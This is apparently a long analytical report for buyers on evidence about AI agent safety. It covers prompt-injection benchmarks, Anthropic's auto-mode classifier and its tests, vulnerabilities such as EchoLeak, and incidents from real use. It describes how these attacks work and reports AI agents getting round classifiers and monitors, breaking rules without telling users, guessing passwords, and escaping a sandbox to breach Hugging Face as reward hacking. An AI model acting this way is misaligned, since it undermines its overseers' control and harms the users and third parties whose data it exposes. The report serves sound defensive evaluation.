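| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro was much harder to break than Nova Micro with a single prompt but much easier in conversation. The rate of successful attacks also didn't change by a fixed factor between single prompts and conversation, since it rose about ninefold for GPT-5.4 and fell by half for Nova Micro. Switching on reasoning lowered the rate for Grok 4.1 Fast in conversation from 88.3 to 43.5 percent.

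Some of the increase probably comes from the attacker having more tries. Cisco used 6,986 prompts in 1,456 conversations, just under five per conversation. At Opus 4.6's single-prompt rate, five independent attempts would have about a 17 percent chance of at least one success. If Cisco counted successes per conversation, that is close to the reported 16.2 percent. For GPT-5.4, the same calculation gives 13 percent, about half the reported rate, so persistence seems to have helped the attacker in other ways. Nova Micro's rate fell, which suggests that the two sets of prompts also differed in difficulty.

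Cisco tested base models rather than agents, and many of its tactics, such as role play, resemble a user trying to talk a model into misbehaving. Its percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a planted email would hijack the mail assistant, but they show that a buyer can't assume a ranking from one kind of attack holds for another.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* uses tasks closer to office work. It takes long professional tasks from an existing benchmark, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and adds attacks based on methods PromptArmor's researchers had found in real products. The attacker might aim to steal data, install ransomware or manipulate a system. Across the first 21 models tested, attacks succeeded in 34.9 percent of cases.

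In PromptArmor's test, Claude Opus 5 failed in 10.0 percent of cases, with a margin of error of 4.2 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 33.3 percent. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rates within 15 attempts were 2.0 percent for Opus 5 and 20.0 percent for Sol. Sol's rate was therefore about three times Opus 5's in PromptArmor's test and ten times Opus 5's on Gray Swan. PromptArmor labels its results k=5, which could mean success within five attempts or an average over five runs. If it means success within five attempts, PromptArmor's attackers succeeded more often with a third as many tries. If it means an average, the difference between the two tests is even larger.

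The office tasks alone may not explain the higher rates, because the attacks were also different. PromptArmor advertises its attacks' high success rates against leading models as a strength of the benchmark, which gives it a reason to prefer attacks that work. Its results are better evidence that Opus 5 can fail in such workflows than of how often it will fail at a particular company.

### Enforcing safety at runtime

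In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) conclude that developers should stop treating safety as a property of the model and have the harness enforce it while the agent works, through preventive and evidential controls. Preventive controls, such as sandboxes, permission checks and output filters, stop a dangerous action before it happens. Evidential controls prevent a task from being marked finished until the log contains proof that software can check without trusting the model.

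For a programming task, the proof might be a saved code change, a record that the test suite ran on that change, and a result with no failures. Each log entry would carry a code calculated partly from the previous entry, so later tampering would show. Similarly, the mail assistant's harness could accept a reply with a delivery date only if the log showed that the agent had looked up that order and found that date.

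Ng and colleagues argue that training gives a model only a tendency to behave well, learned from a limited set of examples, while a rule also applies in unforeseen situations. They add that breaking a rule leaves a visible violation that engineers can fix within hours, whereas reward hacking may go unnoticed. They surveyed 52 incidents between March 2016 and January 2026 and judged that a working harness could have fully prevented 40 and partly mitigated 11. They attributed only one incident mainly to the model's own goals.

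These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Ng and colleagues made the judgements themselves, with hindsight, about a harness that didn't exist at the time, and people can usually think of a rule that would have stopped a known accident. They also sorted the incidents by which harness layer could have helped, so we don't know how many a better model would also have prevented. They treat the survey as a sign of a recurring pattern, not as proof of what caused each incident.

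Ng and colleagues' proof of completion can also fail if the test is faulty, as they accept. The delivery-charge code that recognised only its visible tests, for example, would satisfy their rule. They also accept that proof of completion comes too late to restore a deleted database, which only a preventive control could have saved.

Few agent products firmly require evidence before the agent submits its work. Ng and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 12 agent systems and found that 11 record what the tools return, but only two describe such a requirement, and one of those is a benchmark. Buyers can therefore often get a log of what the tools returned, but they usually have to check the work themselves.

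A review of a Google DeepMind safety case shows the same problem in a more formal document. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. It argued that the model would have to be very good at avoiding detection and understand its own situation to cause such harm, and that tests showed it lacked the necessary abilities.

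In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers report that the published safety case does not specify the system it covers. They couldn't tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its surrounding software, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Chrome and Android. Without this information, they couldn't judge whether the evidence was strong enough for the risk.

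They also argued that severe harm doesn't require great stealth. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. Nobody had to hide anything, because the software already had access to the market and ordinary controls failed. The last two factors in the four-factor formula were enough for a mistake to cause severe harm.

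The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind, which may have had an unpublished description of the system. They also couldn't establish whether the company had used the case to decide on a release or only for research. Their finding is about what an outsider can conclude from the published argument, and a buyer with a system card is in a similar position.

### Better models and tighter limits

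A more robust model still reduces risk in every deployment if everything else stays the same. According to the formula, halving the share of attacks that the model follows halves the expected harm. Some evidence also suggests that robustness carries over between tests. Opus 5 did much better than Sol on both Gray Swan's and PromptArmor's benchmarks, and the two Gemini 4 models led both Gray Swan's tracker and PromptArmor's ranking. In one test of complete agent products, the choice of model mattered more than an added layer of review. Ng and colleagues are therefore wrong to treat the model as a minor part of an agent's safety.

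The reply depends on two conditions. First, the model has to be more robust against the attacks this agent will face. A better score on one test doesn't guarantee that, since Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 swapped ranks between Gray Swan's benchmark and the browser test. Second, everything else has to stay the same. A company that trusts its new model more may let it send messages without approval or open more of the shared drive. If the model follows a tenth as many planted instructions but each one it follows does ten times the damage, the expected harm hasn't changed.

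Strict limits at runtime can also block legitimate work. The Frontier Model Forum describes a proposal that no agent should have all three parts of the lethal trifecta, but the mail assistant needs all three to answer a new customer's question about an order. Limiting it to known senders or approved recipients would block the theft of contracts but leave new customers without an answer. Requiring an employee's approval would let the assistant keep answering them, but people who must confirm hundreds of harmless messages may start to click without reading. Filters must also balance catching attacks against raising false alarms. Opus 4.8 with safeguards did slightly worse than Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's coding test, and Anthropic defended the result as a better balance between the two.

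Ng and colleagues answer that much of the required infrastructure already exists and that the main work, defining the evidence for each kind of task, is done only once. This is plausible for software teams that already run automated tests. But an office assistant gets new kinds of request all the time, so this work would keep recurring. For tasks without a checkable standard, Ng and colleagues would have a person approve any action that can't safely be repeated, which would add work every day.

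A company can limit how much its rules interfere with routine work by applying the strictest ones only to the most damaging actions. The mail assistant could answer routine questions freely but need approval to send an attachment to a new address. CaMeL, a design that the Frontier Model Forum describes, makes finer rules possible. It turns the user's request into a restricted program and tracks where each piece of data came from. A rule could then let the assistant send a contract to an address that an employee typed, but not to one that appeared in an incoming email. Such a rule won't stop the assistant from giving a customer a false delivery date in a message it is allowed to send. The company still depends on the model or a separate check of the answer to prevent that kind of error.

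## Tests of complete agent products

Some testers attack a finished product with its harness, permissions and safeguards all running. Their results cover more of what a buyer will use, though the testers still supply the tasks and data. Anthropic published an unusually detailed set of such results for its coding agent, Claude Code. In August 2026, it made auto mode the default on several subscription plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence for the change, including an outside test of prompt injection and an experiment comparing auto mode with human reviewers.

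### The two layers of auto mode

Claude Code originally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93 percent of these requests, and Anthropic concluded that people stop paying attention after a while. Users could also turn the requests off, but that left nothing to stop a harmful action. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) describes an option between these two, with one automatic check on what the agent reads and another on what it does.

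The mail assistant doesn't run in Claude Code, but the supplier's invoice with the hidden instruction to forward contracts can show how the checks work. The first check, a probe, scans the invoice before the model receives it. If the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning to treat it with suspicion and keep to what the user asked for. The model still receives the invoice, and it might ignore the warning and request a tool call to send the contracts. The second check, the classifier, then compares that request with the user's instructions. The classifier should block the request because no employee asked the assistant to send contracts to a stranger.

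The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the invoice and everything the model wrote, so neither the attacker's text nor a persuasive excuse from the model can influence the decision. This design gives some support to Anthropic's claim that the two layers fail independently, although a well-disguised attack could still defeat both.

Claude Code lets the agent read and search files, and edit files inside the project folder, without checking with the classifier. Users can review those edits through version control. The classifier checks everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. When it blocks something, the agent can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

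A classifier that blocks too many harmless actions would make the agent useless, so Anthropic split the decision into two stages. A quick first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first one flagged. In March, Anthropic reported these results:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real ones) | Overeager actions missed (52 real ones) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
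|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

With the second stage, the classifier blocks four in every thousand harmless actions instead of 85, but it also misses more dangerous ones. It misses 17 percent of overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes further than the user would approve. For example, a user asks for a clean-up of old branches (parallel versions of the code), and the agent deletes the copies on the shared server. The 17 percent is about nine cases out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user.

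### The Trajectory Labs test

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex against indirect prompt injection. The testers used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times for each model and mode. An attack counted as successful if it would have led to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as leaking sensitive data, committing financial fraud or phishing for passwords. Both products used the same browser tools, which Trajectory Labs had built.

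Codex has its own version of auto mode, called Auto-review. Codex normally works in a sandbox, and a second agent decides whether it may take an action that reaches outside. In Full Access mode, Codex has neither the sandbox nor the reviewer. The corresponding mode in Claude Code, bypassPermissions, runs actions without asking the user or the classifier. Anthropic reports the percentages in this table, and the counts follow from them:

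| Product and mode | Model | Attempts that succeeded | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% for each | 0 of 720 for each |
| Claude Code, bypassPermissions | Anthropic's latest models, on average | 0.09% | About 2 of 2,160, if these are the same three models |
| Codex, Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
| Codex, Full Access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |

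No attacks succeeded with auto mode on, but only about two of more than two thousand attempts succeeded without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The test is therefore good evidence that the Claude models tested resist this set of attacks, but it provides little evidence about how many attacks auto mode would stop if a model did not resist them. The browser test in the Opus 5 card is much better evidence for the safeguard, because there auto mode protected models that often failed without it.

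In Codex, Auto-review cut successful attacks on Sol by more than two-thirds compared with Full Access. Even with a reviewer, Sol failed far more often than the Claude models did without one. For a company choosing between these configurations, the model would have mattered more than adding a reviewer, at least against these attacks.

The remaining risk after zero successes in 720 attempts depends on how many of the attempts are independent. If all of them are, the method used earlier for perfect scores rules out a success rate above about 0.4 percent per attempt. If only the 72 scenarios are independent, it rules out only a rate above about 4 percent per scenario, so ten attempts at a new scenario might still produce a success in up to about one case in 25. The second figure is safer to use because repeats of the same scenario tend to end the same way.

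The same uncertainty affects the figure for Codex. Its 42 successes could have come from as few as five scenarios, with almost every attempt succeeding, or from as many as 42, with one success each. The share of vulnerable scenarios could therefore be anywhere from 7 to 58 percent, and a company that wants to fix the weak spots needs to know how widespread they are.

### What the test left out

Anthropic paid for the test and published the results in an announcement promoting the feature. Keeping the scenarios from Anthropic was a sensible precaution because it prevented the company from tuning its models or classifier to them. But Anthropic still had an interest in which tests to commission and which results to publicise. The developer Simon Willison asked for more independent confirmation in his *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), although he agreed that auto mode is better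 than asking people to approve every action.

A bigger limitation is that the testers had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results. Every tested model therefore faced attacks developed on another model. This is a reasonable basis for comparison, but it poorly represents an attacker who practises on the product he wants to break. It is also hard to know which models this favours. Attacks tuned to one Claude model might work better on other Claude models than on Sol, or Anthropic might have fixed Opus 4.7's weaknesses in its later models.

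The results for Opus 5 show that the failure rate depends heavily on the attacks used. With no safeguards, it failed at most about twice in 720 attempts here, or 0.3 percent. In the browser test for its system card, where professional red-teamers wrote the attacks, 3.70 percent of attempts succeeded. The harness and tasks also differed, so the attacks may not explain the whole gap.

Trajectory Labs' shared browser tools made the comparison fairer, but they replaced Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions and the protections built into them. Anthropic therefore says the results measure the underlying model rather than the complete set of safeguards in a given deployment. For example, the test did not measure the protections in Claude in Chrome.

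The configurations also differed in reasoning effort, with Sol at its highest setting and the Claude models at one called "high". Shortly before Anthropic published, OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review, which Anthropic acknowledges could change the results. Sol's 5.83 percent with its reviewer on is higher than the 3.77 percent in OpenAI's own test of the model, probably because the attacks and tasks differed.

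### Human reviewers and the classifier

The case for auto mode also depends on how well people review permission requests themselves. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour it would measure. They worked in an environment built for the study. Once in each session, the research company replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

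The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often each caught something the other missed, which is enough to fill in the full comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the tester and the classifier had each been able to stop a command, together they would have caught 943 commands, only six more than auto mode caught alone. A person who clicks through every request therefore adds almost nothing to the classifier. The remaining 110 commands, about one in ten, would have got past both.

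People stopped about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is a problem for the owner of the mail assistant, who planned to have an employee confirm every message to an outside address.

The study doesn't show that auto mode is safer than human review in every setting. The testers had no project of their own to protect, and someone whose own database is at stake might read more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. More importantly, the study measured people who approve a stream of mostly harmless requests, which is a different job from reviewing two production changes a week. Anthropic accepts this distinction. In March, it wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who already reviews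 every action carefully, and in August it still recommended that people review high-stakes production changes themselves.

In a separate exercise with synthetic attacks, the safety company Apollo Research found that the classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. That result, the 17 percent from March and the 11 percent from the tester study can't be read as a trend, because each comes from a different set of actions. All of these rates are well above zero, though, and an attacker or an overeager agent may get more than one try.

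### A successful attack on auto mode

In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that a targeted attack on Opus 5 in auto mode had worked in 60 to 80 percent of runs, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. The percentages come from three sets of five runs, with three, three and four successes. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate from about 15 to 95 percent, so the test shows that the attack works often but is too small to give a precise rate.

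Crosley reports that Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as informative instead of treating it as a vulnerability to fix. According to this account, Anthropic regards auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and doesn't expect the classifier to catch a determined attack whose steps each look harmless. It named operating-system isolation and limits on network access as the real boundary.

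That position is consistent with Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, which says that protection in the model layer, including classifiers and probes, will never be fully effective and can't stand alone. The environment sets the hard limit. For instance, if a password never enters the sandbox, nobody can steal it from there, whatever the model does.

Rehberger's success and the zero in the Trajectory Labs test can both be correct. Trajectory Labs measured how often a fixed collection of attacks worked, while Rehberger looked for one attack that would work against this particular product, and found it. If his attack had been a 73rd scenario in the test, with ten runs and a success rate of 60 to 80 percent, it would have succeeded six to eight times and raised the overall rate for Opus 5 from zero to about 1 percent. That rate would still look excellent, but an attacker who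 knew which scenario to use would succeed most of the time.

The test may also not have been designed to measure this kind of attack. Willison, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), agreed with a reader that it was not a classic prompt injection, since the model never followed malicious instructions from a website. A perfect score against planted instructions doesn't show that an agent can resist attacks that work without them. Even for planted instructions, the upper bound of 4 percent applies only to scenarios similar to the 72 in the test, and attackers can look for different ones.

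Rehberger saw a contradiction between Anthropic's publicity for the zero success rate and its statement that such attacks are out of scope. Crosley considers the statement honest but thinks Anthropic should never have marketed the number as a property of the product. This criticism has some merit. Anthropic does warn in the August announcement that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, but only near the end, long after claiming that no attack succeeded.

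Anthropic has since narrowed what auto mode approves. In early September, it released a version of Claude Code that no longer automatically approves certain attempts to obtain cloud credentials or get around network limits, unless the user's configuration marks them as expected. Crosley notes that Anthropic doesn't claim these changes would have stopped Rehberger's attack.

No check based on the user's wishes can catch some attacks, as an internal exercise at Anthropic shows. In February 2026, before auto mode existed, a researcher there tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine work but told the agent to send out stored credentials. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic points out that a classifier has nothing unusual to catch when the user types the instruction. Limits on files and network connections would have stopped the theft no matter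 who gave the instruction.

Isolation alone can't protect the mail assistant, which has to reach the mail server. A network rule that allows this also lets harmful messages through, so some check still has to block them.

### OpenAI's own test and independent evidence

OpenAI tested the reviewer in Codex before Trajectory Labs did. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that the reviewer denied 90.3 percent of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3 percent of synthetic prompt injections aimed at running code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2 percent when they included other kinds of attack, such as deleting data. They say this is mainly because the reviewer judged the missed cases not serious enough to deny, and they often agreed with it.

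OpenAI's 99.3 percent is hard to reconcile with Trajectory Labs' later result unless the two tests measured different things. If the reviewer had stopped 99.3 percent of the 137 attacks that succeeded with Full Access, about one would have succeeded instead of 42. The tests used different attacks, and the reviewer may have changed between April and July. The results may also differ because Auto-review checks only requests to act outside the sandbox, so it never examines harm done inside. OpenAI's test started with actions that had already reached the reviewer, while Trajectory Labs counted every attack that achieved its goal. A count of all successful attacks is closer to the actual risk for a buyer.

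Trębacz and colleagues report that their own red-teaming found cases where an attacker could mislead the reviewer into approving a command, and they don't expect this kind of system ever to provide firm guarantees. OpenAI's product documentation likewise calls Auto-review "not a deterministic security guarantee" and recommends using it in addition to good sandboxing and monitoring. The two companies give similar advice about their competing products.

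Outside evidence supports that advice. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a working attack on both Claude Code in auto mode and Codex in Auto-review. A monitor may also have to withstand attempts by the agent itself to get around it. Crosley cites a benchmark called EvasionBench, with 50 tasks that each require an operation the monitor forbids. The agents knew about the monitor, and nobody asked them to defeat it. In the worst results, agents tried to get around it in 98 percent of tasks within three attempts and succeeded in 88 percent. The rates would be much lower in ordinary work, because every task in EvasionBench puts the agent in conflict with the monitor.

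*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a smaller independent test, had a more favourable result. It compared coding agents as finished products, with 15 runs for each kind of boundary. Claude Code never carried out the planted instruction, but it mentioned the instruction in only 11 of the 15 runs. In the other four, a user might not have learned that someone had tried to attack the agent. With so few runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18 percent, even if all the runs were independent. A blind human review also rejected all 31 raw findings from the study's automated checker as false alarms, which shows why people need to check automated grading.

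Comparable figures for Google's products are harder to find. Gray Swan's tracker covers the Gemini 4 models, but not a Google agent with its own permissions and safeguards.

### Which product version was tested

A product test can go out of date even when the model stays the same, because the harness changes. Trajectory Labs tested version 2.1.205 of Claude Code in July. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists 2.1.322 as the current version on 12 November 2026. Some updates between those versions may have made the product safer, but the July test cannot show whether they did.

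Anthropic reports results for Opus 5 in Claude Code 2.1.205, but requests to the model failed in the slightly newer 2.1.206 when *Permission Denied* (2026) evaluated coding agents under security policies. That evaluation used 2.1.206 for all its other Claude models, and Claude Code didn't recognise Opus 5's name until 2.1.219. Trajectory Labs may have had early access or a modified set-up for the test Anthropic reports, since that test used versions available a week before Opus 5 came out. If so, ordinary customers could not have run exactly the combination that scored zero.

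Where an agent is used matters as much as its version. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, but noted that its August data applied specifically to Claude Code. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* adds that interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, while agents built with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for programmers, start in manual mode. A vendor that built the mail assistant with this toolkit would therefore have to switch auto mode on. Even then, results from a coding agent would not show how well the classifier judges business correspondence.

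## Monitoring data, vulnerabilities and incidents from real use

Testers choose the tasks, even when they attack a finished product, but agents in real use also meet situations that nobody thought to test. Evidence about these situations comes from developers who monitor their agents, researchers who look for faults in products already on sale, and companies that report what went wrong. This evidence is closer to a buyer's circumstances than most test results are, but it rarely includes a usable failure rate.

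### Monitoring inside Anthropic

Anthropic's staff used versions of Claude Opus 5 before its release, while automated monitoring checked the company's internal traffic. Anthropic reports in the system card that the model tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. A completion is a single model output, and an agent may need dozens for one task.

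At a million completions a day, this ceiling allows up to 100 attempts a day. The million is only an illustration, since Anthropic gives a percentage but no totals. If the mail assistant handles 500 emails a day and needs four completions for each, there could be up to one attempt every five days. If a programming job takes 200 completions, up to one job in 50 could include an attempt.

Most of the attempts Anthropic describes were small. In one, a classifier wrongly blocked a code change, and an intermediate version of the model ran the classifier to find what had triggered the block and work around it. In another, a nearly final version fetched a web page using a command its instructions prohibited and did not tell the user. Anthropic also found rarer cases of illegitimate access. During an evaluation, an intermediate version accidentally lost its login to a service and tried to get back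 in by guessing common passwords.

According to Anthropic, the model was trying to complete the user's task in these cases and had no goal of its own. That is somewhat reassuring, but the web page case should still concern buyers because the model read the rule, argued in its reasoning that the rule didn't really apply, and didn't tell the user. An office agent that treats a rule like "never send attachments to new addresses" the same way could do real damage.

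The 0.01 percent figure is only a rough guide to the rate for the released model in ordinary work. The monitored traffic includes some evaluation transcripts, and some of the attempts came from earlier versions. Anthropic's staff also give the model different work than a sales department would, and that work comes with different restrictions. The figure includes only the attempts that monitoring caught. If monitoring caught half of them, the true upper limit would be 0.02 percent.

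The monitoring also runs offline, so it can detect an attempt without stopping it. For a buyer, it is mainly useful for showing what kinds of misbehaviour occur when no tester is trying to provoke them. Anthropic found no deliberate underperformance on evaluations, openly malicious actions or long-term attempts to evade oversight.

### Harm in Claude Code sessions

According to Anthropic's August announcement about auto mode, customers using Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission requests but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic attributes the high approval rate to habit, as it did in March, and the study with paid testers supports that reading. The comparison with plans is weaker evidence of habit, because people may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach.

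Many users have already stopped reviewing individual actions. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips all permission requests, and 62 percent of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Without auto mode, these users would realistically run Claude Code with no review of its actions.

Anthropic then compared how often harm occurred under manual approval and in auto mode, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 corresponds to damage such as deleting rows from a business's live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode contained harm of at least this severity that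 the user had not explicitly requested.

These percentages are not rates for all sessions. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its pipeline flagged in each mode, and without those numbers a reader can't tell which mode had more harm overall. In the following example, the shares of flagged sessions match Anthropic's, and the other numbers are invented:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
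| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 72 |
| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Share of all sessions | 0.063% | 0.072% |

Here auto mode does better among flagged sessions but slightly worse overall, because the pipeline flagged three times as many auto mode sessions. That could happen if, for example, the pipeline treated a blocked action as a warning sign. If it flagged equal shares of sessions in both modes, auto mode would do better on both measures. Neither measure includes harm in sessions that the pipeline never flagged.

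The sample also comes only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. It therefore excludes companies that keep their data out of training, and those companies may use agents for more sensitive work or supervise them more closely.

The grader was a model and could be wrong. If it had the error rates from the earlier hack-rate example (90 percent of harmful cases caught, 2 percent of harmless ones wrongly flagged), the true shares of harmful sessions would be about 4.9 percent for manual approval and 0.5 percent for auto mode. Auto mode's advantage would be larger than reported, but most of the auto mode sessions marked as harmful would be false alarms. The grader also had to judge how explicitly a user had asked for something, which people often disagree about.

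Users chose their own mode, which is the hardest problem to correct for. Auto mode was not yet the default in May and June, so the people using it, or their employers, had switched it on. A programmer who works on a live database may keep manual approval because mistakes there could do serious damage. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if both modes were equally safe. The tester study avoids this problem because people and the classifier judged the same commands, but those commands were staged. Both kinds of evidence favor auto mode, which makes it more likely that it is safer than manual approval as people typically use it, but neither shows how large the benefit would be for a particular company.

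Counts of blocked actions are even easier to misread. Anthropic cites the software company Gusto, where about 10 percent of sessions since mid-May have included a classifier block, as evidence that the classifier does real work. But Anthropic's own figures from March suggest that it blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions. In a session with 25 harmless actions for the classifier to check, the chance of at least one false block would be

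1 − (1 − 0.004)^25 ≈ 9.5 percent

All of Gusto's blocks could therefore be false alarms. To find out, somebody would have to read them.

Anthropic describes three cases in which blocking an action was clearly useful, all from its own staff's use of Claude Code. In one, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (small units of running software) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. In the third, somebody asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account. The failed upload is the closest to office work, since a mail assistant that can't save a contract to the shared drive might also try to save it somewhere else.

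### EchoLeak

A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found one, which they called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot might retrieve the email together with internal files and pass confidential details to the attacker. The employee did not have to click anything and would have seen no clear sign of the theft.

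*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes several defences Copilot had against this. One classifier looked for planted instructions in incoming text, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule limited the sites from which the application could load content. Aim's attack got past all of them. The browser rule failed because it allowed one of Microsoft's own services, which could be made to contact other sites.

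EchoLeak shows that the lethal trifecta is harder to apply than it looks. Data could leave through the program that displayed Copilot's answers, because that program could load content from the internet. A buyer who checked Copilot's list of tools might have concluded that it had no way to communicate with a stranger, since it could not send emails on its own. The owner of the mail assistant should therefore count everything that handles the model's output as a possible way for data to leave, including the screen on which employees read the drafts.

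Microsoft repaired the fault on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after Aim reported it, and published an advisory on 11 June. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft classed the fault as critical and told customers they didn't need to do anything. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). (A CVE number identifies a fault in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.) According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft began removing certain links and images from outside content, and reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. Keeping those messages away is safer, but Copilot may then miss information a user wanted.

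A repair on the server protects every customer at once, but it also puts any earlier test of the product out of date.

The EchoLeak fault made data theft possible in a widely used product with several layers of protection, but Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer. Ng and colleagues, who argue for enforcing safety at runtime, therefore overstate the case when they call EchoLeak the first data breach of its kind.

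### Faults in three coding agents

In 2026, the security company Novee found related problems in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Programmers can set up these agents to start work automatically when somebody files a bug report on GitHub, a website for hosting code. Anybody can file one in a public project. Elad Meged of Novee tested the vendors' own GitHub projects, with the default configurations that the vendors ship.

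In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Meged located the fault in the harness and explained that planted instructions only delivered the attack. The harness would approve a command because the command only read data, and a later step would publish the output by default. Each decision was reasonable alone, but together they could put a password on a public page. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Novee demonstrated credential theft and the possibility of tampering with software that other people install.

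The three vendors responded differently:

| Product | What the vendor did |
|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Issued several patches and assigned CVE-2026-54316 |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Rated the fault 10.0 out of 10 and changed which folders the agent trusts when it runs without a person present |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Separated the stages of the workflow in its own project and documented that an instruction file the agent reads can contain untrusted text |

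Google's repair changed the design the most. *Gemini CLI* (2026), an entry in the OSV database of faults in open-source software, reproduces the advisory, which says the change may affect existing automated workflows. OpenAI's repair protects its own project, but customers who built similar workflows have to separate the stages too. Underhill reports that these customers may still be vulnerable.

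Each of Anthropic's patches closed the fault Novee had reported, but Meged then found another way through. He told Help Net Security that the patches showed him where to look next, and that by the last round he could recover secrets without writing anything or leaving an entry in the logs. He criticised paying for each fault separately, because it lets a vendor treat a weakness in the design as a series of isolated mistakes. MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), the official record of one of the faults, lists it as fixed in version 2.1.163 and, as of June, recorded no known exploitation. Trajectory Labs' July test of Claude Code used a later version, 2.1.205.

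Novee builds AI agents for automated penetration testing, so it gains when companies worry about this kind of fault. But the vendors' patches and Google's severity rating confirm that the problems were real. Meged is mostly right to emphasize the harness, although the attack also needed a model that would follow the planted text.

Severity scores of 9.3 and 10.0 measure how bad the damage could be and how easily an attacker could cause it. They aren't probabilities, so a buyer can't use them in place of an attack success rate.

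### The agents that entered Hugging Face

The best documented incident of 2026 involved agents that OpenAI was testing. In July, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models find and exploit software flaws, in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached the internet by exploiting a flaw in an internal service for downloading software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, using flaws in its systems and login credentials that people had left exposed online. They ran code on 41 of the company's production workers (programs that process datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories.

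The agents were trying to pass the test and had inferred that Hugging Face might store solutions to ExploitGym's tasks. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's account of the incident, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This was reward hacking on a much larger scale than writing code that recognises its visible tests.

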